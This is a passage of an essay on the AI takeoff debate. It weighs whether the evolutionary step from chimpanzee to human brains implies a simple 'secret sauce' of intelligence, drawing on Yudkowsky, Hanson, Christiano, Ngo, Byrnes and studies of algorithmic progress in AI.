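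Luck could also explain the short time. If human-level intelligence almost never evolves, observers exist only on the few planets where it did. Yudkowsky's answer draws on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If evolution has to get through several very unlikely steps, then on the planets where it succeeds, those steps should be spread roughly evenly over the planet's history. With five such steps in four billion years, the chance that a given one took six million years or less is about 0.7 per cent. The step from ape to human was therefore probably not one of the very unlikely ones.

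The second premise has held up well, since later studies found that humans and chimpanzees share nearly all their types of cortical neuron. But Yudkowsky also thought that most of the difference was "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that human brains process information in better ways and are not just bigger. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so Yudkowsky reasoned that the change would have taken much less time if size had been enough. This is weak evidence, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth harder, so brains may have stayed small until our ancestors could meet these demands. *Australopithecus afarensis* still had a brain close to a chimpanzee's in size some three million years after the split.

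Yudkowsky's other argument for better algorithms starts from the fact that the brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent, and extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable. The growth suggests that the benefits of larger brains outweighed the extra energy they used, but a richer diet or a more demanding social life could have brought that about without any new algorithm.

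Yudkowsky compared chimpanzee intelligence to a cake and human intelligence to its icing. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* and then needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. But apes inherited brains that had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. Even if the step from ape to human was short, we can't infer from that how complicated an ape's brain is, or how hard it would be to build one.

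### How much of the gain came from culture

Hanson's evidence in the 2008 debate came from technology. In 1968, Douglas Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, and it planned to use its tools to build better ones. A few years later the team lost most of its funding, and it had not become radically more productive. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones. He took a similar view of minds, attributing their abilities to many separate pieces of knowledge and skill.

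Engelbart's failure is better evidence about tools than about brains. Yudkowsky replied that the human brain succeeded where Engelbart failed because of how improvements accumulated and how quickly each one helped produce the next.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding applies the cultural argument to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The largest differences today are symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next. Vinding describes both as steps from zero to one, which can happen only once. Most of the gap also opened late, between early humans and people today, although early humans presumably had a similar potential to ours for learning science and mathematics. If so, we should compare a chimpanzee with a human who lived before writing and farming. The difference would still be large, but much smaller than modern achievements such as the Moon landing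 suggest.

A modest change in the brain could also have had a large cultural effect if it made imitation slightly more accurate, letting knowledge build up where it had previously died out. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of transmission lasts 1/(1 − *p*) generations on average. That is 10 generations at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the first two figures, from work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020).

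Yudkowsky accepts that culture multiplied what humans could do but says this required a capable brain. Even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. Chimpanzees raised among people have not learned to hold a conversation, which supports this point. Genetic changes must have been necessary, but the size of the eventual gain is a poor measure of how much those changes altered the brain.

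Yudkowsky also doubts that humans have passed all the important thresholds, because people share knowledge slowly and imperfectly, whereas machines could copy complete skills. Pope, by contrast, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that most of what an animal learns dies with it, and that culture allowed humans to keep much more. AI developers already keep what a model learns in training, so in his view they cannot get the same jump by preventing that loss.

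### Selection for something else

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as the main defender of gradual progress after Hanson. In 2018, Christiano argued that selection on chimpanzees had not mainly favoured making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, although these abilities partly overlap with what it did favour. Simple changes might therefore make a chimpanzee much better at all three. AI developers aim for usefulness throughout, so they should find such improvements as they go and make steadier progress.

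Christiano can thus accept that a few changes made humans and still deny that AI will advance in a sudden jump. He replied to the secret sauce idea that technologies have rarely depended on one final insight, and he saw no reason why AI should depend on one more than other technologies do.

Ngo gave a 45 per cent chance that apes lack culture mainly because they were not directly selected for cultural skills, a 40 per cent chance that the main reason is that such skills are of little use without better general and social abilities, and a 15 per cent chance that it is that they are too complex to evolve without those abilities. In the discussion below the essay, Ngo defined a simple change as one that about 100,000 years of moderate selection for early forms of culture could produce, so a simple change could still involve hundreds of mutations.

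*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, reviews the arguments for a sudden jump in progress around the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The group had confirmed only about five cases in which a technology advanced by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. People have invented many simple things without causing such jumps, so even a simple recipe for intelligence would not make one likely. The group wanted a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and did not find one in human evolution.

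AI Impacts also inferred from Christiano's argument that if selection had favoured human abilities from the start, there could be animals with chimpanzee-sized brains whose minds were like ours but somewhat weaker. Some people with severe microcephaly learn to talk, which is partial evidence for this.

### Byrnes's simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He describes the cortex as a single learning algorithm, repeated in about 100 million similar units, that starts almost blank and learns from experience. A small genome has to hold the instructions for the whole brain, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, for which nothing on the African savannah had prepared them.

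The generality of human learning is the strongest part of this case. People can learn computer programming, which is too recent for them to have inherited a separate ability for it. The size of the genome is weaker evidence, because 775 megabytes is too small to hold a full wiring diagram of the brain but large enough for a very complicated program.

If the cortex is the secret sauce, chimpanzees must already have most of it, because all mammals have a cortex and those of humans and chimpanzees have nearly the same cell types. The changes on the human line would then have enlarged or adjusted a structure that already existed, and counting them would tell us little about how simple that structure is.

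Readers of the essay raised other objections. One pointed out that hunter-gatherers already burned land and encouraged useful plants, so farming was not such a leap. Another, who had modeled the basal ganglia, suspected that current AI systems lack something like these regions beneath the cortex, rather than a better cortex.

Byrnes also argued that large language models lack the simple core, and that learning from human text limits them roughly to what humans already know. One reader replied that further training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as formal proofs, might take the models beyond that limit.

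Byrnes thinks the core of intelligence could be simple and still take a long time to find, like many mathematical proofs that look elegant in hindsight but were hard to discover. Evolution may likewise have made many more changes than necessary to reach the human brain.

### Four ways to get from an ape to a human

The number of changes and what they did are separate matters. Combining them gives four possibilities, each with different predictions.

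| What happened | What we should find | What it means for a secret sauce |
|---|---|---|
| A few changes enlarged an existing algorithm | The same cells and wiring rules, and single changes with large effects on brain size | Apes already have the main mechanism, and more of it does the rest |
| A few changes created a new algorithm | An ability that apes lack whatever their brain size, and that humans lose if one change is reversed | There is one, and it arose on the human line |
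| Many changes tuned an existing algorithm | Small shifts in timing, synapses and gene activity, with little loss from reversing any one | The main mechanism is old, but getting it to work well took long adjustment |
| Many changes built new parts | New circuits with their own sets of genes, and damage that removes one ability but spares others | There probably isn't one |

The idea that a few changes enlarged the brain fits the similarity between human and chimpanzee brain cells, and the fact that a few extra rounds of stem-cell division can produce many more neurons. It doesn't easily explain the role of *SRGAP2C*, which alters synapses, or why some people can talk despite having perhaps half the usual number of cortical neurons. The idea that many changes tuned the brain explains both more easily. It also fits the thousands of small genetic effects on cognition among living people, although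 those are weaker evidence about differences between species.

There is no direct evidence that a few changes created a new algorithm. Some living people have ancestral versions of *TKTL1* or other genes that changed late, and none is known to lack a basic human ability as a result. But researchers can't make this comparison for older changes that everyone has. The case against many new parts is also incomplete. Studies have found no new type of cortical neuron in humans, but old types could form new circuits, and brain scans are too coarse to rule that out.

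A short list of changes does not guarantee a simple result, because one change can set off a complex programme that already exists. In 1995, Walter Gehring's team in Basel switched on one gene, *eyeless*, in parts of fruit-fly larvae that do not normally make eyes. The adult flies had extra eyes on their legs, wings and antennae. Activating one gene was enough because the fly's genome already had the instructions for an eye, so someone who knew only about that gene would badly underestimate how much it takes to build an eye.

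Many mutations can also have one simple effect. By the rough calculation given earlier, selection could have produced the difference in brain size with 350 to 600 mutations of small effect. If all of them only added neurons, an engineer could describe their joint effect in one short instruction. Someone who counted the mutations could then make the opposite mistake and conclude that the human brain needed hundreds of inventions.

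The limits on how much information selection could have added, from a few kilobytes to many megabytes, don't settle the matter either. Five kilobytes could hold a new learning rule or several hundred adjustments to an old one. To choose among the four possibilities, researchers need to know what the changes do together in a working brain.

### Does progress in AI look like a few big steps?

AI offers a second case for comparing large innovations, small ones and scale. Researchers can retrain a model without a given innovation, which nobody can do with a human brain. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues used this method in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000.

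Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. From other studies, the team estimated that further innovations had contributed less than another tenfold gain, for a total of under 100-fold. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing LSTMs, networks that read text one step at a time, with transformers, which can process a whole passage at once. The benefit of this change grows with scale. Including it, the team could account for a gain of about 6,930-fold.

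A new design's advantage can grow with scale. Suppose an old design needs *C*^1.2 units of computation to match what a new one does with *C*. The two are equally efficient at one unit, but the new design is four times as efficient at 1,000 units and 63 times as efficient at a billion. A test on small models would make the new design look like a minor improvement.

A change in how neurons connect might do little in a chimpanzee-sized cortex and much more in a human-sized one. If so, experiments that put human genes into mice would underestimate the effects of some of those genes. Nobody has shown that any human-specific change behaves this way, but the possibility is a reason not to add up the effects of single changes measured in small brains.

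Even the transformer is hard to count, because this single design, published in 2017, combined several earlier ideas. One was attention, which lets a network weigh the relevance of different words. Hanson could count these ideas separately, while Yudkowsky could point to how much they achieved together.

Another measure of progress is prediction error, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Scaling laws estimate how fast this error falls as developers add computation and data. If it fell faster than estimated, better methods would be a likely cause, but the same rate could result from a few large improvements or many small ones.

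The comparison with evolution has limits. Engineers can replace a whole design at once and discard failures, whereas every intermediate form of a brain had to keep an animal alive. Prediction error and training efficiency also cover much less than the full difference between human and chimpanzee minds. Language models learn from text that people accumulated over centuries, so some of their ability comes from human culture rather than their design, although culture cannot explain the transformer's advantage over an LSTM trained on the same text.
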